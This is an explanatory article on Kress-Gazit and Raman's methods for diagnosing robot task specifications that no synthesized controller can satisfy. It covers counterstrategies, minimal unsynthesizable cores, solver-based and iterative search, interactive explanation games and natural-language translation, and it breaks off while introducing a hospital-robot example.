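# Hadas Kress-Gazit and Vasumathi Raman on explaining robot tasks that cannot be achieved

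## Robot specifications that no controller can satisfy

Hadas Kress-Gazit is a roboticist at Cornell University who builds robot controllers automatically from logical descriptions of a task. Vasumathi Raman wrote her doctoral thesis at Cornell on why this sometimes fails, and later worked at Zoox and Zipline. Raman's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists their papers on the subject, some with other coauthors: a tool description in 2011, a conference paper in 2012, a journal article and two more conference papers in 2013, a paper on minimal explanations in 2014, and a journal article on controlling robots from natural language in 2015.

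Kress-Gazit and Raman start from a *specification*, a formal statement of what the robot must do and what the user assumes about its surroundings. A *synthesis* algorithm then automatically constructs a controller that is guaranteed to satisfy the specification, if one exists. If not, the user learns only that the task is impossible as written.

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) describes a robot that herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting places under ten rules. In the original version, one rule made the robot start herding any cat it sensed unless it was already herding a mouse. Another made it start herding any dog it sensed unless it was already herding a cat, and a third forbade herding a dog and a cat at once. The cat rule made no exception for a dog that appeared at the same time, so it conflicted with the other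 two, and the algorithm produced no controller. A patient person can find such a conflict by hand among ten rules, but would be reduced to guessing with fifty.

In *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies*, Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem (2009) encountered the same problem in hardware design. They write that a user who is told her specification is impossible will be puzzled, since she must have imagined some system that meets it. She also has nothing to run or simulate to find the mistake. In the slides of their first talk on the problem, *Analyzing Unsynthesizable High-Level Robot Specifications in LTLMoP*, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2011) aimed to identify the cause of failure in the logic and map it back to the English sentences the user typed. They did this in LTLMoP, the open-source toolkit from Kress-Gazit's group.

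### From a floor plan to a formula

The 2013 journal article *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, by Raman and Kress-Gazit, uses a map of regions to represent a robot's continuous motion in a logic that has only true or false statements. Their example is a house with six regions. The porch adjoins the living room and the kitchen. The deck adjoins the bedroom and the kitchen. The bedroom also opens onto the living room, and the dining room lies between the living room and the kitchen. At each step the robot either stays in its current region or moves to an adjoining one. Low-level controllers can drive the robot into the next region from any starting point in the current one, so the planner can ignore geometry.

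Everything the task mentions becomes a *proposition*, a statement that is true or false at each step. The robot controls some propositions, such as where it is, whether its radio is on, and whether it is counting in a game of hide-and-seek. The environment controls the rest, which are sensor readings, such as whether a person is in view or a whistle has sounded. Kress-Gazit and her co-authors assume perfect sensors, so the guarantees hold only if the robot's sensors are accurate.

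Linear temporal logic (LTL) then describes how these truth values may change over an endless sequence of steps. Besides the ordinary *not* (¬), *and* (∧), *or* (∨) and *implies* (⇒), it has operators for time:

- ○p means that p is true at the next step.
- □p means that p is true at every step.
- ◇p means that p is true at some step, now or later.
- □◇p combines the last two: at every step p still lies ahead or is true now, so p is true infinitely often.

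LTLMoP translates a restricted form of English into these formulas. "Always not porch" becomes □¬○porch. "Visit porch" becomes □◇porch, which is stronger than the usual English meaning because the robot must keep returning to the porch or stay there.

The specifications all have one shape, which Raman and Kress-Gazit call GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity (1):

(Iₑ ∧ □Aₑ ∧ □◇Bₑ) ⇒ (Iᵣ ∧ □Aᵣ ∧ □◇Bᵣ)

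The left side contains the *environment assumptions*, and the right side contains the robot's requirements. On each side, I sets the initial conditions, A is a rule that holds at every step, and B is a condition that recurs forever. Each side may have many A's and B's, joined by *and*. For the robot, the A's are its *safety requirements* and the B's are its *goals*, also called liveness requirements.

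Kress-Gazit and colleagues give an example of a task written in this template. A robot in a workspace of twelve regions must look for Nemo in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8, and when it sees him it must stay put with its camera on. The assumptions are that the only sensor proposition, *Nemo*, starts false and can change only while the robot is in one of those four regions. The safety requirements are that the robot moves only between adjoining regions, stays put with its camera on whenever it sees Nemo, and keeps the camera off otherwise. The goals are □◇(region 1 ∨ Nemo) and the matching formulas for regions 3, 5 and 8, which require the robot to keep returning to each region unless it keeps seeing Nemo.

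The template cannot express some requirements, such as ◇□p, which requires p to become true at some unknown time and then stay true forever. Kress-Gazit and her co-authors report that they rarely needed it. The restriction makes synthesis faster. Synthesis from unrestricted LTL can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) report in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* that GR(1) synthesis takes on the order of mnN² symbolic steps, where m and n are the numbers of recurring conditions on the two sides and N is the number of states. N can double with every proposition added. The hide-and-seek task below has twelve propositions and therefore 4,096 combinations of truth values, though the rules exclude most of them.

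### Synthesis as a game

The algorithm treats the specification as a game between the environment and the robot. At each step, the environment sets the sensor readings within its assumptions, and the robot sees these and chooses a location and a set of actions within its safety requirements. The robot loses if it ever has no legal move, and wins if the environment ever has none. If play goes on forever, the robot wins if it reaches every goal infinitely often or if the environment fails to meet one of its recurring conditions.

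The "environment" is anything that affects a sensor, such as people, doors and fires. It need not be hostile, but treating it as an opponent covers the worst case. A controller is then a winning strategy for the robot.

Whenever the robot has no winning strategy, the environment has one, which can be used to explain why the robot fails. Könighofer and colleagues call this a *counterstrategy*, a rule for choosing the next sensor readings from the current state of play so that the robot always loses. It is a finite-state machine and must satisfy the specification's assumptions, so a user cannot object that the environment broke the rules. Sometimes one fixed sequence of readings defeats the robot whatever it does. Könighofer and colleagues call such a sequence a *countertrace* and prefer it when one exists, because the user has only one sequence to follow.

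A drawback of the worst-case view is that a single permitted environment, however unlikely, is enough to make a task unachievable, because the synthesis algorithm does not account for likelihood.

### Unsatisfiable or unrealizable, deadlock or livelock

Raman and Kress-Gazit call a specification *unsynthesizable* when no controller can satisfy it in every permitted environment. They classify such specifications partly by the environment's role. A specification is *unsatisfiable* if the robot fails whatever the environment does, and *unrealizable* if the robot could succeed in some permitted environments but not in others. For example, a robot told to patrol a building whose two halves are not connected has an unsatisfiable task. If the halves are connected by a door that somebody might close, the task is unrealizable.

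They also ask how the robot fails. In a *deadlock* it reaches a state from which no move obeys its safety requirements. In a *livelock* it can keep moving legally forever, but one of its goals stays out of reach. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, give a small example of every combination, set in a hospital and in a row of rooms:

| | Deadlock | Livelock |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsatisfiable** | Start in the kitchen. Avoid the kitchen. No legal starting state exists. | Start in the kitchen. Avoid the hall. Keep visiting room r3. The only way to r3 is through the hall. |
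| **Unrealizable** | Start in room r5. When you sense a person, do not be in r5. When you sense a person, stay where you are. A person appears. | Start at the left end and keep visiting the goal at the right end. When you sense a person, do not be in r5, which lies on the way. The person sensor stays on forever. |

In all four examples, the robot must also keep its camera on, but that requirement plays no part in any of the failures. A minimal core leaves out such irrelevant requirements. It is a set of requirements that conflict, but that no longer conflict if any one of them is removed.

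The contradiction in the kitchen example is immediate, but an unsatisfiable deadlock can take longer to appear. Suppose a robot that is not hiding must hide at the next step, and a robot that is hiding must both hide and not hide at the next step. A robot that starts out not hiding can make one legal move and then has none. Checking single steps misses this, so Raman and Kress-Gazit find deadlocks by working backwards. They collect the states in which some permitted reading leaves the robot with no legal move, add every state from which the environment can force the robot into that collection, and repeat until there are no more states to add. If the final collection includes a starting state, the environment can force a deadlock from there.

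The unrealizable livelock in the table has a countertrace, an endless sequence of "person" readings. Every unsatisfiable specification also has a countertrace, since any permitted sequence of readings is one.

Some of these failures occur because an English instruction and its translation into logic mean different things. LTLMoP translates "If you are sensing whistle then do porch" as □(whistle ⇒ ○porch). A person would take the instruction as an order to head for the porch, but under the formula the robot must be on the porch one step after it senses the whistle. This is impossible from the bedroom because the living room is in between, so a whistle while the robot is in the bedroom produces a deadlock.

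Other specifications fail because an assumption is missing. Raman and Kress-Gazit's 2012 paper, *Automated Feedback For Unachievable High-Level Robot Behaviors*, describes a firefighting robot that patrols the same house, stays with anyone it finds and radios for help, and carries hazardous items out to the porch. It may be on the porch only if it is carrying something. Synthesis produces a controller with 216 states for this task. If the line assuming that no person appears while the robot is on the porch is deleted, no controller exists. The robot starts on the porch empty-handed, so if a person appears, one rule requires it to stay and another requires it to leave.

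### Controllers that succeed by doing nothing

Synthesis can also return a useless controller. A GR(1) specification is an implication, so it is true whenever its assumptions are false. If the assumptions contradict each other, they can never all hold, and every controller satisfies the specification.

Raman and Kress-Gazit give an example with the requirements "Always not porch" and "Visit porch", which cannot both be satisfied. They then add the assumption that the whistle both sounds and does not sound. No sensor reading can meet that assumption, so the environment has no legal first move and the robot wins immediately. The algorithm returns a trivial controller with a starting state and no transitions. A robot running this controller in the hide-and-seek house stays on the porch counting indefinitely, although the porch is the one region the safety requirement forbids.

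The assumptions about the environment can also be consistent at first and become impossible to satisfy later, for example once the robot has been on the porch. A robot that can reach the porch can then go there, leave the environment without a legal move, and satisfy the specification without reaching any of its goals. In both cases the tool reports success, which is arguably worse than a bare "no", because a user who sees a finished controller has little reason to look for a mistake. Raman and Kress-Gazit therefore check the assumptions as well as the requirements, and warn the user when a controller has no transitions.

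### Fire, a person and the porch

One example of theirs shows why a counterstrategy may have to respond to the robot. The robot starts on the deck of the same house and must visit the porch infinitely often. If it senses a person, it must not enter the kitchen. If it senses fire, it must not enter the living room. The user assumes that a person and a fire never appear at the same time. (The radio must also stay off, which makes no difference here.)

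The robot has two ways to the porch: from the deck through the kitchen, or from the deck through the bedroom and the living room. Since the sensors can never close the kitchen and the living room together, the task looks feasible. Play goes like this:

1. The robot is on the deck. The environment turns on *person*, which closes the kitchen. The robot can stay or go to the bedroom. Suppose it goes to the bedroom.
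2. The environment turns off *person* and turns on *fire*, which closes the living room. The robot can stay or return to the deck. Suppose it returns.
3. The environment turns off *fire* and turns on *person*. The robot is back where it was after the environment's opening move.

The environment's counterstrategy is to show a person for as long as the robot is on the deck, and fire for as long as it is in the bedroom. The environment never has to block both routes at once, because the robot can only stand at the entrance to one of them at a time. The robot always has a legal move, so this is a livelock. The task is unrealizable but not unsatisfiable, because in a house with no fire and no people the robot would walk through the kitchen to the porch and stay there.

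According to a comment in the specification, the environment "can win by alternating fire and person". This is true only if the alternation depends on the robot's movements. If the readings alternate at every step regardless of where the robot is, starting with *person*, the robot can wait on the deck for one step, enter the kitchen when *fire* replaces *person*, and reach the porch on its third move.

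No fixed sequence of readings can defeat the robot, so there is no countertrace. Suppose the robot knows the second reading before it makes its first move. If that reading does not include fire, the robot goes to the bedroom, then the living room, then the porch. If it does include fire, it cannot include a person, so the robot waits on the deck, then goes through the kitchen to the porch. No reading ever closes the bedroom, the deck or the porch, and once on the porch the robot can stay there, which satisfies □◇porch. A controller cannot use this strategy because it must choose its first move before it sees the second reading.

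Könighofer and colleagues express this problem in the simple formula □(y ⇔ ○x), where the system sets y and the environment sets x. At every step, the system's output must match the environment's next input. A matching output sequence exists for any input sequence known in advance, but no system can guarantee a match when it must choose each output before seeing the next input.

The assumption that seems to help the robot makes the failure harder to explain. Without it, the environment could show fire and a person together forever, which would be an easily understood countertrace. The assumption rules this out, so no single list of readings proves that the task cannot be achieved, and the user has to see how the environment responds to the robot. Raman and Kress-Gazit built an interactive game to show this.

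### The hide-and-seek failure

In their other main example, a robot plays hide-and-seek in the house, moving between three roles. It counts while the other player hides, seeks once it hears the ready whistle, and hides after finding the other player. Its sensors are *whistle*, *found_target* and *been_found*. The user assumes that all three are off at the start and that no two are ever on together. The robot starts on the porch, counting, and must never hold two roles at once.

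"Hiding is set on found_target and reset on been_found", runs one rule, and "counting is set on been_found and reset on whistle", runs another. A role that is set stays on until something resets it. Three of the resulting formulas matter here:

- □(found_target ⇒ ○hiding)
- □((counting ∧ ¬whistle) ⇒ ○counting)
- □(¬○hiding ∨ ¬○counting)

While the robot is counting, the environment can turn on *found_target* and leave *whistle* off. The first formula then requires the robot to hide at the next step, the second requires it to keep counting because no whistle has sounded, and the third forbids doing both. The robot has no legal move, so the game deadlocks almost immediately.

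In hide-and-seek, a player who is still counting cannot have found anybody, but the specification doesn't include this fact. Its formulas allow the environment to switch *found_target* on or off whenever the other two sensors are off. Each of the robot's rules is reasonable, and the problem is that the user didn't think to write down this assumption.

Raman and Kress-Gazit add it, but this fixes only the counting role, because hiding and seeking have the same gap. If the whistle blew while the robot was hiding, it would have to hide and seek at the same time, and if *been_found* came on while it was seeking, it would have to seek and count at the same time.

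## Finding the smallest set of conflicting requirements

The hide-and-seek specification has thirteen lines, and only three of them cause the first deadlock. Between 2011 and 2013, Raman and Kress-Gazit developed a series of tests to point users to such lines. The tests reliably identify the kind of failure but locate it much less precisely.

The tests that need the least computation look for contradictions within each part of the specification. They check whether any state satisfies the robot's initial conditions, whether the robot has a legal first move from there, and whether each goal can hold in a state that the robot may legally enter and leave. LTLMoP stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which compactly encode the truth values that satisfy a formula, so each test only has to check whether a set is empty.

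To find contradictions that take several steps to appear, LTLMoP has to analyze the game. It first runs the backward search for deadlocks. If the environment cannot force a deadlock, the failure is a livelock, and LTLMoP looks for the blocked goal. It removes all the goals, adds them back one at a time, running synthesis after each addition, and reports the goal at which synthesis first fails. Raman and Kress-Gazit argue that one of these tests will catch every unsynthesizable specification, so the user always gets a diagnosis.

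The drawback is that the tests treat the safety requirements as a single block. In the example where fire and people keep the robot away from the porch, LTLMoP highlights the porch goal and every safety requirement, including the irrelevant rule about the radio. For the firefighting robot, it highlights every initial condition and every safety requirement.

### What counts as a minimal core

Hardware designers had already worked on narrowing down such conflicts. In 2008 Cimatti and colleagues defined minimal explanations of unrealizability and found them by removing, one after another, requirements that didn't help explain the conflict. Könighofer and colleagues built on this a year later, and Raman and Kress-Gazit adapted that group's counterstrategy algorithm for robots.

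For their 2014 paper, Raman and Kress-Gazit took the definition of a core from Boolean logic. Write the specification as φₑ ⇒ φᵣ, where φₑ contains all the environment assumptions and φᵣ all the robot's requirements. A *minimal core* is a subset φ* of the robot's requirements such that

- φₑ ⇒ φ* is unsynthesizable, and
- φₑ ⇒ φ′ is synthesizable for every φ′ that contains some but not all of the requirements in φ*.

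A controller that satisfies a list of requirements also satisfies any shorter list taken from it, so we only need to remove each requirement on its own to check the second condition.

A minimal core is not always a *minimum* core, which has the fewest requirements of any core. A specification could have one minimal core of two requirements and another of nine. Raman and Kress-Gazit settled for minimal cores because many Boolean solvers return them, and they knew of no practical algorithm for finding minimum ones.

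The definition holds the assumptions fixed. Könighofer and colleagues do the same, because dropping an assumption would allow environment behavior that the user had deliberately excluded. As a result, a core cannot include an assumption the user forgot, such as the one missing from hide-and-seek.

A core can also consist of assumptions about the environment. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a method for finding robot controllers that can succeed by making the environment break those assumptions. The method removes the robot's initial conditions and safety requirements and gives the robot a single impossible goal. If the robot can still win, it must be falsifying an assumption, and the software can then reduce the assumptions responsible to a core.

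### Unrolling the requirements for a solver

A SAT solver searches for truth values that make a Boolean formula true. If there are none, it can return a minimal set of conflicting *clauses*, the *or*-statements that make up the formula. Boolean formulas have no operators for time, so Raman and Kress-Gazit give every proposition a separate copy for each step, such as kitchen⁰ and kitchen¹. Unrolling a safety requirement □A to depth *d* then means replacing it with copies of A, one for each step from 0 to *d*.

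For an unsatisfiable deadlock, they combine the unrolled requirements with the initial conditions and increase *d* until the solver finds a conflict. It must find one eventually, since in a deadlock of this kind every sequence of legal moves comes to an end. The robot that has to start in the kitchen, avoid the kitchen and keep its camera on fails at depth 0:

kitchen⁰ ∧ ¬kitchen⁰ ∧ camera¹

The solver returns the first two terms. LTLMoP records which sentence produced each clause, so it can highlight the two sentences about the kitchen and leave out the one about the camera.

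This does not work for an unrealizable task. Some sensor readings would let the robot succeed, so the solver would pick those and report no conflict. Testing every sequence of readings would take a number of formulas that grows exponentially with *d*. Raman and Kress-Gazit avoid this by taking the readings from the counterstrategy.

Take the robot in room r5 that must both leave the room and stay put when it senses a person. The counterstrategy is to show a person at the next step. The formula fixes the robot's current position and the next reading, and applies the rules for one step. The solver returns this core:

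r5⁰ ∧ person¹ ∧ (person¹ ⇒ ¬r5¹) ∧ (person¹ ⇒ (r5¹ ⇔ r5⁰))

With a person in view, the third term makes r5¹ false, but the fourth makes it equal to r5⁰, which is true. The contradiction doesn't depend on the camera rule or the map, so the conflicting set excludes them. A depth of one step is enough because the counterstrategy has already brought the robot to the point of failure.

On the firefighting task, this method highlights only a few safety sentences, including the rules to stay put while the radio is on and to keep off the porch unless carrying something. Raman and Kress-Gazit report that removing any one of the highlighted sentences makes the task achievable.

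Livelocks are harder because nothing goes wrong at any particular step. The formula contains the environment's readings for *d* steps, the unrolled safety requirements, and a clause that puts the robot at its goal at step *d*. Whether the core is useful depends on *d*. In the hallway example, a person sensor that stays on closes r5. When *d* is 8 or less, the core contains only the map, because the robot could not reach the goal that quickly even if r5 were open. From *d* = 9 onwards, the core includes the rule about people and r5.

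Raman and Kress-Gazit had no efficient way to find the right depth. The number of possible states is a safe but very large upper bound. They used a fixed depth of 15 for most of their examples and suggested the greatest distance between two states of the counterstrategy as a rule of thumb. That rule fails on their hallway example. With the person sensor always on, the robot can only move among the four rooms before r5, so the greatest distance is 3. At depth 3, the core contains only the map.

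The livelock method also needs a countertrace, since the formula can encode only one fixed sequence of readings. The fire-and-person task has no countertrace, so at a large enough depth the solver would find a route to the porch instead of a conflict. Raman and Kress-Gazit considered encoding every path through the counterstrategy, but the resulting cores often consisted of the constraints describing those paths rather than anything the user had written.

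How often this matters depends on the specifications. Könighofer and colleagues found countertraces for about 80% of their faulty hardware specifications, and for all the specifications they had first reduced to a core. Reducing them first would not help here, because the countertrace is supposed to help find the core.

### Dropping requirements one at a time

For the remaining livelocks, Raman and Kress-Gazit use a slower algorithm that needs neither a depth nor a countertrace. It starts with the blocked goal, a starting state from which the robot cannot achieve it, and all the safety requirements. It then removes each safety requirement in turn and tests whether the rest is synthesizable, putting the requirement back if it is and discarding it permanently otherwise.

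On the fire-and-person task, with the porch as the goal and the deck as the starting state, it runs as follows:

1. Remove "If you are sensing person then do not kitchen". The robot can now always go through the kitchen to the porch, so synthesis succeeds and the rule goes back.
2. Remove "If you are sensing fire then do not living". The robot can now go through the bedroom and the living room, so this rule goes back too.
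3. Remove "Always do not radio". The environment can still keep the robot from the porch, so the algorithm discards the rule.

The map is also part of the safety requirements, and it stays because without it the robot could jump straight from the deck to the porch. The core is therefore the two rules about closed rooms, together with the map, the starting state and the goal. The assumption that fire and a person never appear together was never a candidate for removal.

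The final set is minimal if it is unsynthesizable and removing any requirement makes it synthesizable. It is unsynthesizable because the original set is, and the algorithm discards a requirement only when the rest stays unsynthesizable. The algorithm kept each requirement *r* in the final set because the set it had at that moment became synthesizable without *r*. Later steps only removed requirements, so the controller that worked for that larger set without *r* also works for the final set without *r*, and removing *r* therefore makes the final set synthesizable.

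The first part of the proof relies on the blocked goal being unachievable by itself, which is not always true. Suppose a robot starts in a hall between two rooms, must stay forever in whichever room it enters first, and has the goals of repeatedly visiting each room. It can achieve either goal but not both. Adding goals one at a time would identify the second goal as the blocked one, but a specification with only that goal is synthesizable. Every test would then succeed, and the algorithm would keep every safety requirement, relevant or not. To find the conflict, it would have to consider sets of goals as well.

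The same algorithm handles deadlocks if a condition that is always true replaces the goal.

### Costs and timings

Raman and Kress-Gazit put the cost of the iterated algorithm at

O(s · (mnΣ)³)

where *s* is the number of safety requirements, *m* and *n* are the numbers of recurring assumptions and goals, and Σ is the number of combinations of truth values. An extra safety requirement adds only one more test. An extra proposition doubles Σ and so multiplies the bound by eight. The SAT method computes a counterstrategy once and then calls the solver repeatedly. Its formulas can in the worst case be exponentially larger than the original requirements, though they stayed small in practice.

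The 2014 paper gives only a few timings, measured on a laptop-class 1.3 GHz processor. Most solver calls took less than a millisecond, but in a variant that forbade the robot from entering r5, each call took about 60 seconds. In the fire-and-person example, each synthesis call took about 5 milliseconds. Because these are times for single calls on small examples, they are weak evidence of which method would handle a large specification better. Raman and Kress-Gazit left a systematic comparison to future work.

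### How minimal the cores are

A specification can have several minimal cores, but the iterated algorithm returns only one. Which one it returns depends on the order of removal and on the starting state. Maoz and Shalom's 2021 paper, *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, illustrates this with a lift that serves three floors. Its requirements include starting on the first floor, never moving up unless somebody has pressed a button, and visiting every floor infinitely often. If nobody presses a button, the lift cannot leave the first floor.

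This small specification has six minimal cores. One consists of the starting floor, the rule about moving up, and the goal of visiting the second floor. Another replaces that goal with visiting the third floor. Three more leave out the starting floor and combine the rule about moving up with a pair of goals, since a lift that must keep visiting two floors eventually has to go up again. A user who sees only one core may fix it and find that the specification still fails.

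The SAT method can also highlight more sentences than necessary, because the solver guarantees a minimal set of clauses, and one sentence can produce several clauses. Suppose a user writes "Start in the kitchen", "Avoid the kitchen, and if you are in the kitchen turn on the camera", and "Never turn on the camera". The solver may return the clauses that put the robot in the kitchen, turn on the camera there and forbid the camera. No two of these clauses conflict, so the set is minimal, but the method highlights all three sentences even though the first two already contradict each other.

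For unrealizable deadlocks, Raman and Kress-Gazit compute a core at each deadlocked state in the counterstrategy and highlight the union of these cores. This union can be larger than necessary. Suppose rules C and D conflict at two deadlocked states, and rules A and B also conflict at one of them. The solver may return A and B for that state and C and D for the other, so the user sees four rules even though C and D are enough to explain both deadlocks.

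The union can also be too small, because each one-step formula starts from the deadlocked state and leaves out how the robot got there. In the earlier example, the robot must hide if it is not hiding, and must both hide and not hide once it is hiding. Only the two contradictory rules conflict in the deadlocked state. But without the rule that made the robot hide, it could stay out of hiding forever, so all three rules belong in the core. Unrolling from the starting state finds all three, as does the iterated algorithm. The one-step method explains the final conflict well, but its output does not always meet the 2014 paper's own definition of a core.

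### Faster searches and complete lists

Removing requirements one at a time is slow when most of them are irrelevant. Könighofer and colleagues instead used *delta debugging*, which splits the requirements into two halves and tests each. If one half is still unsynthesizable, the algorithm discards the other. If neither is, it tests smaller pieces and the sets left after removing each piece. On average, this took about half as many synthesizability checks as one-by-one removal. Over sixteen faulty hardware specifications, the total time fell from about 31,500 seconds to 1,660, though one specification took eight times longer because the large reductions came late.

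Maoz and Shalom's QuickCore algorithm adds knowledge about GR(1) to delta debugging. Tests run faster with fewer goals, so QuickCore deals with the goals first. If the specification fails even without goals, it drops them all, along with the environment's recurring conditions, which cannot affect a game that the robot loses in finitely many steps. Otherwise it reduces the goals as a set, since several goals together may be at fault. It then reduces the safety requirements and finally the initial conditions. Throughout, it keeps or removes all the formulas from one written rule together, so the core is minimal in terms of the rules the user wrote.

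Maoz and Shalom tested QuickCore on 40 unrealizable specifications that undergraduates had written for Lego robots, and on 30 artificial hardware specifications. It was somewhat slower than delta debugging on many of the easiest cases, which took a tenth of a second or less, but it did better as the cases got harder. It was about 17 times faster on the robot specifications that took delta debugging 10 to 100 seconds, and more than 60 times faster on those that took longer. The cores were typically less than a fifth the size of the full list of requirements. Although they were minimal rather than minimum cores, they were only slightly larger than the smallest that Maoz and Shalom could find, averaging 4.5 requirements against 3.9 in the larger set of student specifications.

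Of the 40 student specifications, 28 had more than one core, and four had at least 100. Maoz and Shalom's second algorithm, Punch, looks for all the cores. It finds one, then removes each of its members in turn from the full specification. If the specification becomes synthesizable, that member belongs to every core. If not, the remaining requirements must contain another core, and Punch searches them. In the lift example, only the rule about moving up belongs to all six cores, so it is the only requirement for which removing it alone would make the task achievable.

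Punch found every core for 36 of the 40 student specifications within ten minutes, while a naive search did so for fewer than half. *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (2024) addresses a similar problem for a version of temporal logic over finite sequences, but it covers only unsatisfiable formulas and includes no adversarial environment.

Raman and Kress-Gazit had also hoped for a solver-based method that could work without first writing out the whole counterstrategy. In 2025, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues presented one in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*. Their method is for *shields*, components that override a learned controller when it is about to break a safety rule. They unroll the specification to *k* steps and ask a solver for a sequence of inputs that leads to a violation whatever the system does. In their example, the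 environment chooses an integer x and the system an integer y at each step. If x is below 2, y must be greater than 1 at the next step. Otherwise, y must be less than x. If the environment chooses 1 and then 2, the system's second y must be strictly between 1 and 2, and no such integer exists.

Such a sequence is a finite countertrace. When there is none, the solver can look for inputs that depend on the system's earlier moves, and for an unrealizable safety specification it will find them at some depth. This search is much slower. With the faster of their two encodings, searches for fixed sequences of up to 100 steps took 8 to 14 seconds, plus a few seconds of preparation. Searches for dependent inputs over only 10 steps took between six minutes and an hour and a half. The method returns moves for the environment rather than a set of requirements, so the user learns how the system fails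 but not which sentences to change. It also covers only safety requirements, so it can't explain livelocks such as the one with fire and a person.

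## Presenting the conflict to the user

A core lists the conflicting requirements but doesn't show how they conflict. In the fire-and-person task, the core contains the rules that close the kitchen and the living room. The user has assumed that a fire and a person never appear together, so the two rules may look harmless. LTLMoP therefore offers a game as well, in which the user plays the robot and tries to carry out the task.

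### Playing the robot

LTLMoP plays the environment, following the counterstrategy to set the sensor readings at each step. The user then clicks a region on a map to move the robot and toggles buttons to turn its actions on or off. LTLMoP blacks out any region that the safety requirements forbid, and shows an error message if the user chooses a forbidden action, such as turning on the radio in the fire-and-person task. In the hide-and-seek task, the game ends immediately with a "Checkmate" message because the robot has no legal move.

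Hardware designers already had a similar interactive tool, RATSY, which grew out of work by Könighofer and colleagues. Raman and Kress-Gazit adapted the idea to robots, and they argue that a game is especially needed to explain livelocks. A list of moves could demonstrate a deadlock, because it happens after finitely many steps. But a livelock goes on forever, and the sensor readings may depend on what the robot does, so a written demonstration might have to cover every route the robot could try. In the game, users see only the environment's responses to the moves they choose.

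Raman and Kress-Gazit expect the problem in the fire-and-person task to be clear after three steps, when the robot is back on the deck and the kitchen is closed again. They don't report testing this with users. Losing the game doesn't prove that the task is impossible, since a better player might have won. That guarantee comes from the synthesis algorithm, and the user has to trust it.

The early version of the game blocked moves without giving a reason. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, the 2015 journal article by Lignos, Raman and colleagues, added a reason. When the user attempts a forbidden move, a SAT solver takes the robot's current state, the state the user wants and all the safety requirements, and returns a core for that single step.

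Suppose the user gives a hospital robot two instructions, "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen". The first becomes a separate goal for each room, in effect requiring the robot to join the user whenever the user is in that room. The counterstrategy places the simulated user in the kitchen and keeps them there, because the robot only has to meet each goal infinitely often and a brief visit would not defeat it. The player sees this on the screen, along with the current goal and a map on which the kitchen is black. If the player tries to move the robot into the kitchen, the game refuses the move and displays "Avoid the kitchen" as the reason.

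A core for this task would contain the same two sentences but would not show that they conflict because the user may go into the kitchen. The game shows this, so it can help users notice an assumption they forgot to write down. Lignos and colleagues suggest either dropping the ban on the kitchen or assuming that the user never goes there. Only the first repair is apparent from a list of conflicting sentences.

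With only one-step reasons, the player still has to work out part of the explanation. In the fire-and-person task, a player on the deck would learn that the rule about people keeps the robot out of the kitchen, and a player in the bedroom would learn that the rule about fire keeps it out of the living room. Neither reason explains why the environment can always block whichever room the robot is about to enter.

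Larger specifications make the game harder to use. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, warn that users may struggle to understand counterstrategies for larger systems. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, make the same point.

*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), which used a different tool, reports that playing against a counterstrategy often helped the forklift's developers find their mistakes. But one counterstrategy had 3,735 states, and the program for playing against it was too large to compile. So the developers had to work through a text version by hand, including long chains of nearly identical states. They eventually found that the environment could confirm the same lift twice in a row.

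In *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017), Boteanu, Arkin, Kress-Gazit and colleagues replace the game with questions. Their software first adds the robot's current sensor readings to the specification. If the task is still unrealizable, the software uses the counterstrategy to work out which extra assumptions would help, and asks the user in English to accept or reject them. It repeats this until synthesis succeeds or the user has rejected every suggestion. The user no longer has to discover the missing assumption, but the controller's guarantee depends on the user's answers being right.

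### From English to logic and back

Users of LTLMoP's restricted English still had to understand a good deal about the logic behind it. The system in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) let them write ordinary English instead. The 2015 article extended the system's English explanations to unrealizable tasks and added a user study.

The language software is called SLURP, short for Situated Language Understanding Robot Platform. It processes a command such as "Carry meals from the kitchen to all patient rooms" in three stages:

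1. It labels each word's part of speech and works out the grammatical structure. Commands leave out their subject, so SLURP restores it.
2. It looks up the verb in VerbNet, a large database of English verbs and the arguments they take. "Carry", "lug" and "haul" share a meaning there, so SLURP treats them alike. It identifies the meals as the thing to carry, the kitchen as the source and the patient rooms as the destination.
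3. It applies templates for that kind of action to produce LTL formulas.

The templates distinguish between commands that the restricted English would treat alike. "Patrol the hallway" means that the robot should keep returning, so it becomes □◇hallway. "Go to the hallway" asks for only one visit, but every GR(1) goal has to hold infinitely often. SLURP gets around this with a new proposition *m*, a memory of having been in the hallway:

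¬m ∧ □(○m ⇔ (m ∨ ○hallway)) ∧ □◇m

The memory starts false, becomes true when the robot enters the hallway, and then stays true, so one visit satisfies the goal forever. "Don't go to the hallway" needs no memory and becomes the safety requirement □¬hallway.

These extra propositions would make a core hard to read. If a user writes "Go to the kitchen" and "Don't go to the kitchen", the core includes the formula that defines *m*, which the user never wrote. SLURP therefore records every step of the translation in a *generation tree*. The user's sentence is the root, the LTL formulas are the leaves, and short descriptions such as "Visit 'kitchen'" connect them.

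SLURP explains a core by tracing the core's formulas back through the tree to the user's words. In this example, it reports that the robot cannot achieve "Visit 'kitchen'", which came from "Go to the kitchen", and lists "Don't go to the kitchen" as part of the problem.

The drawback is that somebody has to connect verbs to robot actions in advance. Simple actions need only a short entry, but someone who knows LTL has to write the formulas for an action such as carrying. Language models can now do much of this translation, though not perfectly. In *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025), a system built on them reached 88% accuracy on tasks other than navigation.

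### The hospital robot

Lignos and colleagues show how this works with a robot assistant in a small hospital. The user gives it four instructions:

1. Keep the camera off in every restricted area.
2. Avoid the lounge.
3. Begin in the central hall, hall_c.
4. Keep the camera on at all times.

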